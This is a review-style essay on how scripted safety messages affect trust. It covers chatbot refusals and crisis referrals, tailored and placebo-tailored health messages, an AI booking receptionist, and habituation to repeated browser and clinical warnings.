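# How People Respond to Scripted Safety Messages, and What Happens to Trust

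## What a scripted safety message is and how trust in it is measured

A scripted safety message is one whose wording an organisation fixes in advance and reuses with little or no change. Examples include the warning on a medicine packet, the notice a social media platform sends when it removes a post, the sentence a chatbot gives when it declines a request, and the crisis-line number at the foot of a news story about suicide. Researchers in public health, computer security and human-computer interaction have studied how people respond to such messages. Their work shares the question of whether fixed wording makes people trust or follow the next piece of advice less. Annoyance alone doesn't show a loss of trust, because a passenger can find an airline's safety briefing tedious and still believe it.

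### Three replies, four properties

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they have felt low since losing their job and have hardly slept for two weeks. The company behind the chatbot could have it answer in at least three ways:

- Fixed wording: "I can't provide medical advice. If you are struggling, please speak to a doctor. In a crisis, call or text 988."
- Fixed wording with a reason: "I can't provide medical advice, because I can't examine you or see how you are doing next week. If you are struggling, please speak to a doctor. In a crisis, call or text 988."
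- A reply fitted to what the person said: "Losing a job and then two weeks of sleep would wear most people down. A doctor can help with both the mood and the sleep, so mention both when you book. If you ever think about harming yourself, call or text 988 at any hour."

988 is the United States crisis line. All three replies tell the person to see a doctor and to use this number in a crisis. That is their required content, meaning the facts and actions that the message must always convey. The fitted reply differs from the bare script in several ways at once, because it is longer and warmer, drops the disclaimer, and mentions the job and the sleep. Most people would probably guess that people respond best to the fitted reply, but even if they did, we couldn't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. People confuse four properties in particular.

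A message is fixed if its wording stays the same each time it is used, and varied if the wording changes. It is tailored if the sender used information about the recipient to write or choose it, and generic otherwise. A chatbot that rotated ten paraphrases of the bare script would vary the wording without tailoring it. A health website could tailor its message using only fixed text, by choosing among six pre-written paragraphs based on a visitor's answers.

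Researchers do not agree on what "tailoring" and "personalisation" mean. In *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024) collected 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation. They would reserve "tailoring" for if-then matching on group characteristics, and "personalisation" for inserting a user's name or drawing inferences about the individual. An older definition by Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman, quoted in *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, ties tailoring to "one specific person" and to an individual assessment. That sense is more useful for safety messages, where the interesting contrast is between general and individual advice. Perceived tailoring is a separate concept, meaning the recipient's belief that a message was written for them. A line such as "This information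 is especially designed for you" can strengthen that belief even if the sender knows nothing about the reader.

Whether a message includes a reason is independent of both. The reason can be as fixed as the rest of the text. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some participants saw a stock refusal and others saw the same refusal with a reason attached.

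Whether a message is human or automated depends on who or what sends it. People often infer this from how scripted the message sounds, but they can be wrong, since a call-centre worker reading from a card is a human delivering fixed text. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant called the exchange "not human" because it seemed to follow a predetermined flow. The participant was right that it wasn't human, but the chatbot ran on a large language model, which composes its sentences afresh, so the script they sensed was probably more in the order of the questions than in the words.

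A single screen can also show both scripted and composed text. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small classifier over conversations to detect possible suicidal thoughts. When the classifier flags a conversation, a standard banner with helplines for the user's country appears next to Claude's reply.

### Why organisations use scripts

The best reason to script a safety message is correctness. One wrong digit in a phone number makes the rest of the message useless, and the right number depends on where the reader lives. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT referring people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. A scripted message also stays the same however long the conversation runs. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's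 safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that went against its training.

Scripts are also easy to check. A clinician and a lawyer can read one paragraph and approve it, and the phone number in it is either right or wrong. Generated replies vary, so they need ongoing checks, and their correctness is reported as a percentage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the checks for one update: detailed guides to good and bad replies, automated graders, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewing more than 1,800 responses. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single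 messages that showed clear risk, and in 86% of longer test conversations. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages will have changed.

Organisations have three other reasons to script safety messages. Everyone gets the same words, whether they write fluently or can barely type. If a case ends badly, the organisation can show exactly what the person read and who approved it. Once the text is finished, sending it again costs almost nothing.

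Sending everyone the same message also has drawbacks. If a helpline changes its number, every recipient gets the old one until somebody notices. Identical words may not amount to equal treatment when one reader is a bit sad and another is in danger.

### Trust, and the things people mistake for it

Trust is a person's belief that a source is competent, honest and well-meaning. Researchers usually divide it into three components. Ability is skill in a particular area, so people may trust a bank's fraud warnings but ignore its views on mortgages. Benevolence is wanting what is good for the recipient, apart from any gain to the source. A patient can believe that a hospital is medically competent and still suspect that it wrote a leaflet to protect itself from lawsuits. Integrity is keeping to principles that the recipient accepts, including honesty. Predictability is rightly left out, because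 a source that reliably puts itself first is also predictable.

The components of trust are hard to tell apart in questionnaires. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item scale with statements such as "DiscoveryAI (ZhengheAI) is likely reliable." It found a correlation of .966 between the underlying factors for benevolence and integrity, which means the scale barely distinguished them. The study therefore replaced its three-part version of trust with two parts, "human-like trust" and "functionality trust". Su's student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, similarly separates cognitive trust, which rests on competence, from affective trust, which rests on a sense of care. Among Su's 227 participants, cognitive trust predicted adherence to the advice whatever the stakes, but affective trust predicted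 it only when the stakes were low. This is one small study, but it is a reason not to report "trust" as a single number, since a warmer script might raise the component that matters less in an emergency.

Satisfaction is how much a person liked the reply. Nahar and colleagues measured it separately from the perceived accuracy of the answers and the overall rating of the system. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also collected separate ratings of frustration, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again. A person can hate a refusal and still think it honest. Perceived fairness is a person's judgement of how they were treated, based on whether the sender applied the same rule to them as to others and whether anyone would listen if they objected. A user may think the removal of their post was unfair without doubting that the platform can spot spam.

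Reliance is what a person does with advice, as distinct from what they say about its source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that chat records show what users typed next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. Reliance doesn't always match trust. A person may ring a crisis line they doubt because nothing else is open at three in the morning, while someone who trusts it completely may not ring because their partner is in the next room.

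### Why more trust is not always better

Scoring a safety message only by how much trust it leaves behind would be misleading, because people can trust a system too much as well as too little. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of how people come to rely on automated systems, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted its navigation system and failed to step in when it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators distrusted automated controllers, rejected them and lost the benefit of using them. Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, which means that it matches what the system can do.

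By that standard, some losses of trust are improvements. A reader who had taken the chatbot for a doctor should trust its diagnoses less after reading "I can't provide medical advice." The loss becomes harmful if the reader also starts to doubt the phone number in the next sentence. Ideally, the reader's trust would have what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of a system and can fall for one without falling for all.

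People do not reliably learn to calibrate their reliance on an assistant without help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions on science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued for the correct answer every time (helpful), half the time, or never (unhelpful). When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers conclude that track record made no difference. They call this trust, but it is reliance in the terms above. Quiz questions are very different from a crisis line, but safety advice tends to resemble the no-feedback condition, because a person who sees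 a doctor on a chatbot's suggestion seldom finds out what would have happened otherwise.

### Four ways a script could lower trust

The simplest possibility is that the script seems irrelevant. Ten Klooster and colleagues describe health communication work as starting from the idea that people engage more with information they see as relevant to them, and that this engagement is what changes behaviour. If so, readers would stop paying attention to generic text before they took in what it said. The sleepless person who gets the bare script may also conclude that the chatbot didn't understand what they wrote, which is a judgement about its ability.

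A script can also seem to protect the sender. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review by Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), treats this suspicion as a concern about deception. People who suspect an ulterior motive contest the message, its tactics or its source; contesting the source is called source derogation. The review also cites evidence that people who have met deceptive advertising grow sceptical even of unrelated advertisements from other companies. Whether a liability notice has a similar effect is an open question, but if it does, the distrust would spread to messages from other senders.

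OpenAI seems to worry about stock phrases of this kind. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes sample replies to a user who says they might kill themselves. One reply, marked as a violation, begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", even though it goes on to give the lifeline. The approved reply also gives the lifeline, but first acknowledges the user's feeling of having let people down. OpenAI doesn't object to all disclaimers, since it asks elsewhere in the document for a short disclaimer, or a recommendation to see a professional, in answers on medical and legal matters. These examples reflect a company's judgement about wording and aren't evidence of how readers respond.

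A third candidate is reactance, the resistance people put up when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes it as a causal chain in which a person has a freedom, something makes it harder to exercise, and reactance follows. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* stresses that people may go beyond ignoring a message and do the opposite of what it advised. According to Fransen and colleagues, the usual triggers are forceful phrasings such as "you must", and suggestions or indirect requests can avoid the problem. The cause would then be the commanding tone, so a tailored order should provoke people as much as a scripted one.

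*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* uses a fairly standard questionnaire to measure reactance. Some items cover the perceived threat to freedom ("The message tried to pressure me"), and others cover anger ("This message makes me feel annoyed") and negative thoughts. A reader who was merely bored or felt misunderstood would also agree that the message was annoying, so researchers need the threat items before they can call annoyance reactance.

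Finally, repetition may make people stop paying attention. This is habituation, a declining response to a stimulus that repeats without change, and experiments on browser and hospital alerts have tracked it directly. It doesn't necessarily reduce trust, because a person can stop noticing a warning that they would fully believe if they read it. But habituation and distrust look the same in a log of who clicked and who didn't.

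The four explanations make different predictions, including about carry-over, the effect of one message on how a later message from the same source fares.

| If the script... | People would... | Timing and carry-over | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| seems irrelevant | say it wasn't meant for them, with little anger; rate ability lower | From the first message; a relevant later message still gets a hearing | Tailoring, or perceived tailoring; a mere paraphrase should not |
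| seems to protect the sender | rate benevolence and integrity lower, ability about the same | From the first message; doubt carries over to later advice | A reason that concerns the reader; a less defensive opening |
| provokes reactance | report pressure and anger, argue back, sometimes do the opposite | From the first message; carry-over if the later message also commands | Softer wording that leaves a choice, whether fixed or varied |
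| has lost attention through repetition | notice and act less, with trust ratings unchanged | Only after several exposures; a message that looks new recovers | Any visible change in wording or design |

These are inferences from theory, and some of the signs overlap. Fransen and colleagues (2015) knew of no study that had tested which motives for resistance lead to which kinds of resistance. They report that people who felt threatened by a message rated its source as less expert, less objective and less trustworthy. Reactance could therefore look like a loss of trust on every component if researchers measured trust only while people still felt threatened. The causes are even harder to separate in real scripts, because a stock liability line is often generic, unexplained, defensive and repeated many times. If an organisation replaces such a line with a warm personal reply and its ratings rise,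 it learns that the overall change worked, but very little about which part mattered.

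## Health advice written for everyone and health advice written for one person

Health researchers have compared generic advice with tailored advice since the late 1980s, mostly in programmes to help people stop smoking, exercise more, eat better or go for breast screening. These experiments usually measure what people did afterwards or what they thought of a leaflet, and rarely whether they trusted the sender. Even so, they are some of the best evidence on what an organisation loses by sending everyone the same message.

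### From a questionnaire to a message

Computer tailoring is older than today's chatbots, and the computer usually selects prewritten messages rather than composing new ones. *The Role of Engagement in a Tailored Web-Based Smoking Cessation Program* divides the process into three parts: an assessment of the person, algorithms that turn the answers into relevant messages, and a protocol for delivering those messages clearly. The algorithms can be very simple. In OncoActive, an exercise programme for people who have or have had prostate or colorectal cancer, participants fill in a questionnaire and if-then rules pick the right passages from a message library, according to *Development of a computer-tailored physical activity intervention*.

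Suppose a smoking programme asks people how they last relapsed and who they live with. One rule might include the paragraph on alcohol if the last relapse happened over a drink. Another might drop the paragraph on asking housemates to smoke outside if nobody else at home smokes. Two smokers could then get different letters made entirely of pre-approved text. An organisation could tailor a safety message this way and still give everyone the same phone number.

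A leaflet that opens with "Dear Maria" uses information about Maria but gives her the same advice as everyone else. A leaflet for pregnant smokers is targeted, meaning it is designed for the group and every member gets the same one. Reviews disagree on what counts as tailoring, which affects the studies they include. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, excluded messages that went unchanged to a whole population but accepted using a participant's name as a tailoring strategy. *Key Elements and Theoretical Foundations for the Design and Delivery*, a review of text messages that encourage people to take their medicines, counted 33 studies (64%) as tailored. In one of these, the researchers had adapted only the patient's name and the timing and frequency of the texts. An average effect reported for tailored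 messages may therefore include some that were barely tailored.

Writing the library takes a lot of work. *Feasibility of generating structured motivational messages for tailored physical activity coaching* (Ghantasala, Albers and colleagues, 2023) describes exercise messages tailored to a person's mood (three levels), confidence (two levels) and progress (five levels). Two health psychologists wrote 60 messages to cover the 30 possible combinations. A fourth factor with four levels would have raised the number of combinations to 120.

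### What tailoring adds

Meta-analyses report the benefit of tailoring as an effect size, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The average benefits of tailoring are small and similar across reviews. *Does tailoring matter* (Noar and colleagues, 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed materials, with 58,454 participants, and found a correlation of .074, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Across 40 studies of web-based programmes, with about 20,000 participants, the advantage was 0.14 standard deviations at the end of the programme and 0.16 at follow-up. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) covered 88 programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and mammograms and found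 benefits for all four. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* gives the 2010 meta-analysis's figure for smoking as 0.16, from 32 studies in which the comparison group got either untailored help or only an assessment.

Few people can picture 0.16 of a standard deviation, so quit rates are more helpful. In those smoking studies, 20 out of 100 people in the tailored groups said they weren't smoking at the final follow-up, compared with 14 out of 100 in the comparison groups. Tailoring therefore produced 43% more quitters, but Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, warn that relative figures like this make effects seem larger than they are. They recommend absolute numbers with the same denominator.

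Six extra quitters per 100 may also be slightly too high. If we start from 14 quitters per 100 and convert the effect size of 0.16 through an odds ratio, we get about 18 in the tailored group. The iQuit protocol also cites a Cochrane review of self-help materials, in which smokers given tailored materials were 1.31 times as likely to quit, which also gives about 18. A fair estimate is four to six more quitters per 100 smokers, with around 80 still smoking. The gain for mammograms is similar. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* quotes Krebs and colleagues as finding that 56 out of 100 women in the tailored groups kept up with screening, against 50 in the comparison groups.

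These averages often mix two comparisons, because some control groups got generic advice and others got none. Hao and colleagues separated the two in a review of 24 randomised trials of exercise messages for people with or at risk of long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. They pooled 18 of the trials and found that tailored messages increased exercise by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no messages, and by 0.16 compared with general health information. If exercise levels follow a bell curve, a random person who got tailored messages would be more active than a random person who got none about 58 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Compared with someone who got general information, they would be more active about 55 times out of 100.

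The Cochrane evidence was strongest for tailored materials compared with no help, and only suggested an advantage over standard materials. Other reviews show the same pattern. *Tailored Web-Based Smoking Interventions and Reduced Attrition* cites a review in which programmes that were both tailored and interactive did moderately better than comparisons such as a printed self-help guide, but no better than active ones such as counselling. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* reports a meta-analysis of computer-delivered programmes for smoking and drinking. The effect was 0.22 against placebo-type comparisons and 0.10 against active ones. This meta-analysis deserves less weight because its quality was rated "critically low" and it wasn't specifically about tailoring.

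For an organisation that already sends a decent generic message, the smaller number, 0.16, is the relevant one. Even that may overstate the benefit of tailoring, because Hao and colleagues judged half of the trials they reviewed to have a moderate to high risk of bias. They also found no strong evidence that any one way of tailoring worked better than the others.

Some findings hint at what helps. Krebs and colleagues found that effects shrank once a programme ended, but that programmes which kept reassessing people did better over time than those which assessed them once. In Project Quit, a web-based smoking programme, researchers varied how deeply they tailored several elements of the advice. According to C4TBH's *project quit*, the more elements were highly tailored, the more likely people were to have quit at six months. The elements that stood out were a success story about another smoker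 and the personalisation of the message's source. Personalising the source is closer to trust than most of what these programmes vary, because it concerns who seems to be speaking.

These effect sizes measure behaviour, often self-reported, rather than trust. In Latimer, Brawley and Bassett (2010), *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, tailored messages did better than the control in 10 of 12 studies, all of which relied on self-reported exercise. An early review, *How effective is tailored print communication*, comes closest to measuring trust. It found that people read and remembered tailored print more than untailored print, and saw it as more "relevant and/or credible", but that wording leaves unclear whether credibility improved or only relevance.

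### Generic text that looks personal

Tailored advice gives different people different information, but it also looks as if someone wrote it for them, and that appearance might help by itself. Webb and colleagues tested this with "placebo tailoring", named after the dummy pills in drug trials. They randomly assigned 240 adult smokers to a standard booklet, a slightly personalised one or a heavily personalised one, all containing identical advice about smoking. The more personal the booklet looked, the more highly smokers rated it. Their readiness to quit and their confidence showed only trends in the same direction. *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment* (Valle, Queen and colleagues, 2018) explains that heavy personalisation had a greater effect on readiness among smokers who already thought well of tailored advice.

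Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages*, then tried to change those expectations in an experiment with 205 smokers in four groups. Half would get a standard booklet and half a heavily personalised one, again a placebo. Within each half, some first got a letter that built up their expectations of the kind of booklet they would receive. Webb measured everyone's expectations 7 to 10 days later and then posted the booklets.

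The letters did change what people expected. Smokers given the personalised booklet rated its content more highly, were readier to quit, gave the material more thought, and made more progress towards quitting than those given the standard one. The letter improved the first three outcomes. Progress towards quitting isn't the same as quitting, and 205 people is a small sample, but the result is stronger than the first experiment's because it goes beyond what smokers thought of a booklet.

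A message can therefore have an effect because it seems tailored, even when it isn't. This fits the idea that people stop paying attention to a script because it seems irrelevant to them. It also makes the meta-analyses harder to interpret, since some of the 0.16 might come from the appearance of personal attention. Subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much, because the two kinds of study used different outcomes and materials.

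The effect also occurs outside text. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* describes an experiment in which 102 adults received painful heat on the forearm while attached to a sham machine that supposedly delivered a pain-relieving current. Some participants heard that the machine was personalised to their genetics and physiology, and the rest heard that it reduced pain in general. The first group reported more relief, by 0.20 standard deviations in the main sample of 85 (plausible range 0.04 to 0.36).

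An organisation could exploit this by writing "specially designed for you" above its standard text, but for a safety message I doubt the benefit would justify the risk. The claim would be false, and a reader who compared messages with a friend could find that out. The organisation would be risking its reputation for honesty to get a slightly better rating for one leaflet. It could instead explain truthfully why its standard advice is good. Some of Webb's letters raised expectations of the *standard* booklet, and on average across both booklets the letters helped.

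A much larger experiment found far less. Valle and colleagues recruited 1,945 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant answered questions about their smoking, exercise, eating or weight and got a tailored report. The researchers varied three features of it:

- The introduction described the report either as tailored especially for the reader or as based on research that may help people.
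- The advice either told people what to do or asked them questions. One version told people to step on the scale every morning, and the other began "How can you fit weighing into your daily routine?"
- The report either did or didn't include a role model with similar habits, called Bill or Rachel, who had managed to change.

None of the three made an overall difference to how engaged people were or what they thought of the messages. The role model slightly raised smokers' confidence that they could quit, from 3.14 to 3.31. The introduction helped or hindered depending on the topic and on what else was in the report. For smoking, confidence was highest when the "tailored" introduction came with a role model, but for the other three topics it was highest when the standard introduction came with both a role model and the question-style advice. It is hard to draw general conclusions from such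 inconsistent results, and the result for the other three topics only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = .048).

The most likely reason the label mattered so much less here than it did to Webb's smokers is that everyone in the larger study got a report that really was tailored. They had just typed in their own habits, and the report discussed them, so a sentence calling it personal added little, whereas Webb's standard booklet gave smokers no reason to think it was written for them. It is also possible that Valle's participants, who spent about 16 minutes on the whole task for $1.25, did not read the introduction closely. Either way, the result is a reason not to expect much from a change of phrasing alone.

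People do say that generic wording puts them off. Ghantasala and colleagues asked 60 people to imagine themselves in various situations and rate the psychologists' messages from −5 (very demotivating) to 5 (very motivating). Tailored messages averaged 2.33 and generic ones 1.32. That gap is nearly half a standard deviation, roughly three times the effect that the meta-analyses find on behaviour, so ratings probably overstate what tailoring would achieve. When participants described what demotivates them, 40% of the answers mentioned clichés, empty platitudes or false positivity. One participant said they would rather have a generalised message delivered by "an automated system, not a doctor". This hints that a doctor who recites a script may lose trust that a machine wouldn't. Some participants (7%) also found too much empathy demotivating.

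### Messages from a language model

Health programmes that use a language model don't need to write a library of messages, because the model can compose a new one for every combination of answers. But they lose the chance to check every message in advance, as they can with a fixed library. The reviews don't yet show what programmes gain from using these models. *Enhancing patient knowledge and behaviour through digital health communication* pooled trials of apps, websites, social media, telehealth and AI-enabled programmes, but it included too few AI-enabled programmes to compare them with the rest.

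Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring*, did test different styles of model-written advice. Their 158 participants read scenarios about everyday choices, some personal (diet, sleep, spending) and some social (travel, saving water, voting). They then told a chatbot that they planned to ignore the recommended behaviour. In the diet scenario, for example, a person with high blood pressure was about to order a large fast-food meal. The language model GPT-4o composed the chatbot's answer in one of three styles:

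- Direct: "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke", followed by what to eat instead.
- Polite: a suggestion that left the choice open, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- Verbal leakage: a disapproving slip that the chatbot then corrected, as in "something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle", followed by a gentler suggestion.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
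|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers showing an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite style did better on everything except surprise. The direct style provoked reactance, sometimes to the point of defiance. One participant said it "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", but added that they knew the chatbot was correct. If only behaviour had been measured, this reaction would have been recorded as distrust.

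Many people found the polite chatbot bland. Some described it as generic or automated, and one said, "I felt it was just already printed up," although GPT-4o had composed each reply in response to what that participant had typed. The stress chatbot with the "predetermined flow" also seemed scripted, probably because of the order of its questions. The polite chatbot more likely gave that impression because its courtesy never varied. An organisation that paid for varied wording might get little credit for it.

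Verbal leakage seemed human to many participants, who compared it to a sarcastic friend. Others felt shamed, and one said they would probably be too upset to eat. Another doubted the chatbot's competence because of its odd phrasing, calling it "not a very reliable thing to base decisions off of". I think that doubt rules the style out for safety advice, even if it gets people's attention. People could easily mistake a hesitation in the middle of a dosage or a phone number for uncertainty about the number.

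The experiment doesn't settle how to word such advice in practice. Participants imagined a choice and stated their intentions, but nobody checked what they later did. The polite messages were often longer and sometimes gave a reason, so they differed in more than tone. The study had no human-written version, so it can't show whether a model words advice better than an expert. The questionnaires measured reactance and persuasiveness, while trust came up only in free-text comments like the one about reliability.

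### An AI receptionist for cervical screening

Real patients have complained about some of the same things. Asa is a generative AI receptionist that invites patients of a north London GP surgery to book cervical screening over WhatsApp. For *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot* (2026), Dippold, Ghosh and Mold interviewed seven patients there and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening. The University of Surrey summarises their findings in *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026).

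Patients who liked Asa, an AI, called it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful". Several said its name and female presentation made it easier to disclose something sensitive, such as cancelling because of a period, than it would have been with a male receptionist. Seeming personal was an advantage here, and it might affect whether someone gets in touch at all about an intimate examination.

Other personal touches backfired. Many patients found it intrusive when Asa followed up within 24 hours. The pressure to reply quickly felt especially unfair to people with mental health problems, neurodivergent conditions or demanding caring responsibilities. Patients also found "Let's book you in" aggressive, although its writer presumably meant to sound helpful. A receptionist can say this to someone who has just asked for an appointment, but Asa's patients hadn't asked for one, so the phrase assumed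 a decision they had yet to make.

The most consistent complaints were about ethics, including data security, impersonation and the blurring of the line between human and machine. Asa told patients that they could "chat to me as if I am a real person", which many found suspicious. This complaint, unlike those about tone, is directly about trust. The invitation was meant to make a machine seem more personal, and it made people wonder what was being hidden from them. Placebo tailoring also offers the appearance of personal attention, but Webb's smokers had little reason to question a booklet, whereas these patients were deciding whether to discuss their health with an unfamiliar contact on WhatsApp.

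Two of the researchers had helped design Asa's language, according to the University of Surrey's *Surrey researchers support NHS first WhatsApp based appointment scheduling*. That makes the criticisms more credible, because these two were partly criticising their own work. But the study relied on interviews and a survey, and didn't randomly assign patients to different wordings. We can't know from it whether the people who disliked "Let's book you in" booked anyway.

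## Warnings people see again and again in browsers, hospitals and weather forecasts

Most of the smokers and patients in the tailoring experiments saw a message once or a few times, whereas a car's seat-belt chime can sound on every trip. A driver who has heard it a thousand times may ignore it because they no longer notice it, because they are sick of it, or because they stopped believing it after it kept going off for a bag of shopping on the passenger seat. These problems need different remedies. A new sound might help with the first and fewer chimes with the second, but the third requires a more accurate sensor.

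Researchers have studied repeated warnings for many years in browsers, hospitals and weather forecasting. The browser experiments provide the best evidence that people stop noticing repeated warnings, and the weather experiments provide the best evidence that people stop believing them. These two effects are much harder to separate in hospitals.

### Security warnings that change their appearance

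Habituation, the fading response to a repeated stimulus, wears off at least partly after a rest. The usual explanation for the fading is that the brain builds a model of what it has seen and automatically compares each new sight with that model. When a warning matches the model, the brain damps its response, and the person relies on the model instead of looking properly, without deciding to ignore the warning. This explanation suggests repeatedly changing how the warning looks so that it no longer matches.

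Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested that remedy in two experiments. In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days in a row, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw 20 warnings that never changed and 20 that appeared in four versions: with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Each warning appeared four times a day, for three seconds each time, mixed in with ordinary software screens.

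People looked at the warnings less as the week went on. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 by the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up the loss. Brain scans and eye movements both showed that people got used to changing warnings more slowly than fixed ones. Overnight recovery was no better for the changing warnings, so their benefit came from slowing the decline.

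The first experiment tested only 15 people, and viewing 260 images a day in a scanner is unlike normal computer use. A person who looks less at a warning may also still recognise it at a glance and respond correctly, so the second experiment measured behaviour. For 15 weekdays, students used an app store that the researchers had built but claimed to have no connection with. Each day they chose three apps to install on their own Android phones and ranked them.

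Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time, or sell their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew this list. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 always saw the same warning design, and 47 saw a warning that kept changing among 16 designs, half of them animated.

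Students who saw warnings with a fixed design and students who saw a changing design both began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, the first group was rejecting 55% and the second 76%. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average, so rejections can fall a lot even when warnings are infrequent.

The researchers changed only the warning's appearance, not its meaning, so the experiment didn't test varied wording. But it suggests that new wording may not have the same effect. The list of permissions differed from app to app, so even the students with the fixed design saw new text in the same frame, and their compliance still fell. Vance and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the contents of a dialog box changed after people had got used to it, and only 14% noticed immediately. An organisation that rotates ten paraphrases in the same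 grey box may find that few people read far enough to notice.

Inattention seems to explain the students' behavior better than disbelief in the warnings. At the end of the study, they rated how concerned they had been about each permission on a scale from 1 to 7. The four risky ones averaged 6.03, and harmless ones such as setting an alarm averaged 1.97. Even people who regularly installed risky apps by the third week seem to have still thought the permissions were dangerous. The ratings aren't quite a measure of trust, since the researchers had told the students which permissions to worry about.

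Vance and colleagues concede that a "crying wolf" effect may also have contributed. Nobody who installed a risky app came to any harm, so the students could have learned that the warnings didn't matter. This was equally true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them, but it could explain part of the 11-point fall among the students whose warnings kept changing.

### Getting used to one message and missing another

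Habituation to one message can also affect a different message that looks similar. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with 600 people who were sorting online pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a box showed their score, and they had to click a button to continue. A simulated browser warning replaced the score box after the first picture for some people and after the fifteenth for others, who had by then dismissed 14 score boxes.

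Each person saw one of four warnings. The table shows roughly how many people clicked through each one, converted from the odds the researchers report.

| Warning | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through after no score boxes | Clicked through after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Strong | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Fairly strong | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Weak | 3% | 3% |
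| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Weak | 13% | 8% |

Dismissing score boxes made people more likely to accept the two warnings that resembled them, although the result for the add-on warning only just reached significance. It had no detectable effect on the other two warnings. The score boxes had never been wrong and had nothing to do with security, so they gave people no reason to lose trust in the warnings. This kind of carry-over requires no judgement about the source.

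The researchers also checked whether people were getting tired. Some people saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. If 14 boxes had worn people out, they should have reacted differently to the duck late in the task than at the start, but their speed was about the same. This result rules out only the tiredness that a five-minute task could cause. It doesn't rule out that people became faster partly because they had learned where to click.

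*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports three more experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging. Habituation again spread from ordinary notifications to security warnings, but it spread less when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. The paper argues that habituation spreads unconsciously, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification.

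An organisation that wants people to notice a safety message should therefore look at everything else it sends in the same format. If a helpline number appears in the same style of box as a cookie notice, people will probably dismiss it just as quickly, even if the message is well worded and they have never seen it before.

### Computer alerts that clinicians override

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another the patient is taking, or that the patient is allergic to it. Clinicians can usually dismiss, or override, these alerts and carry on. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the overall override rate for drug-interaction alerts at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

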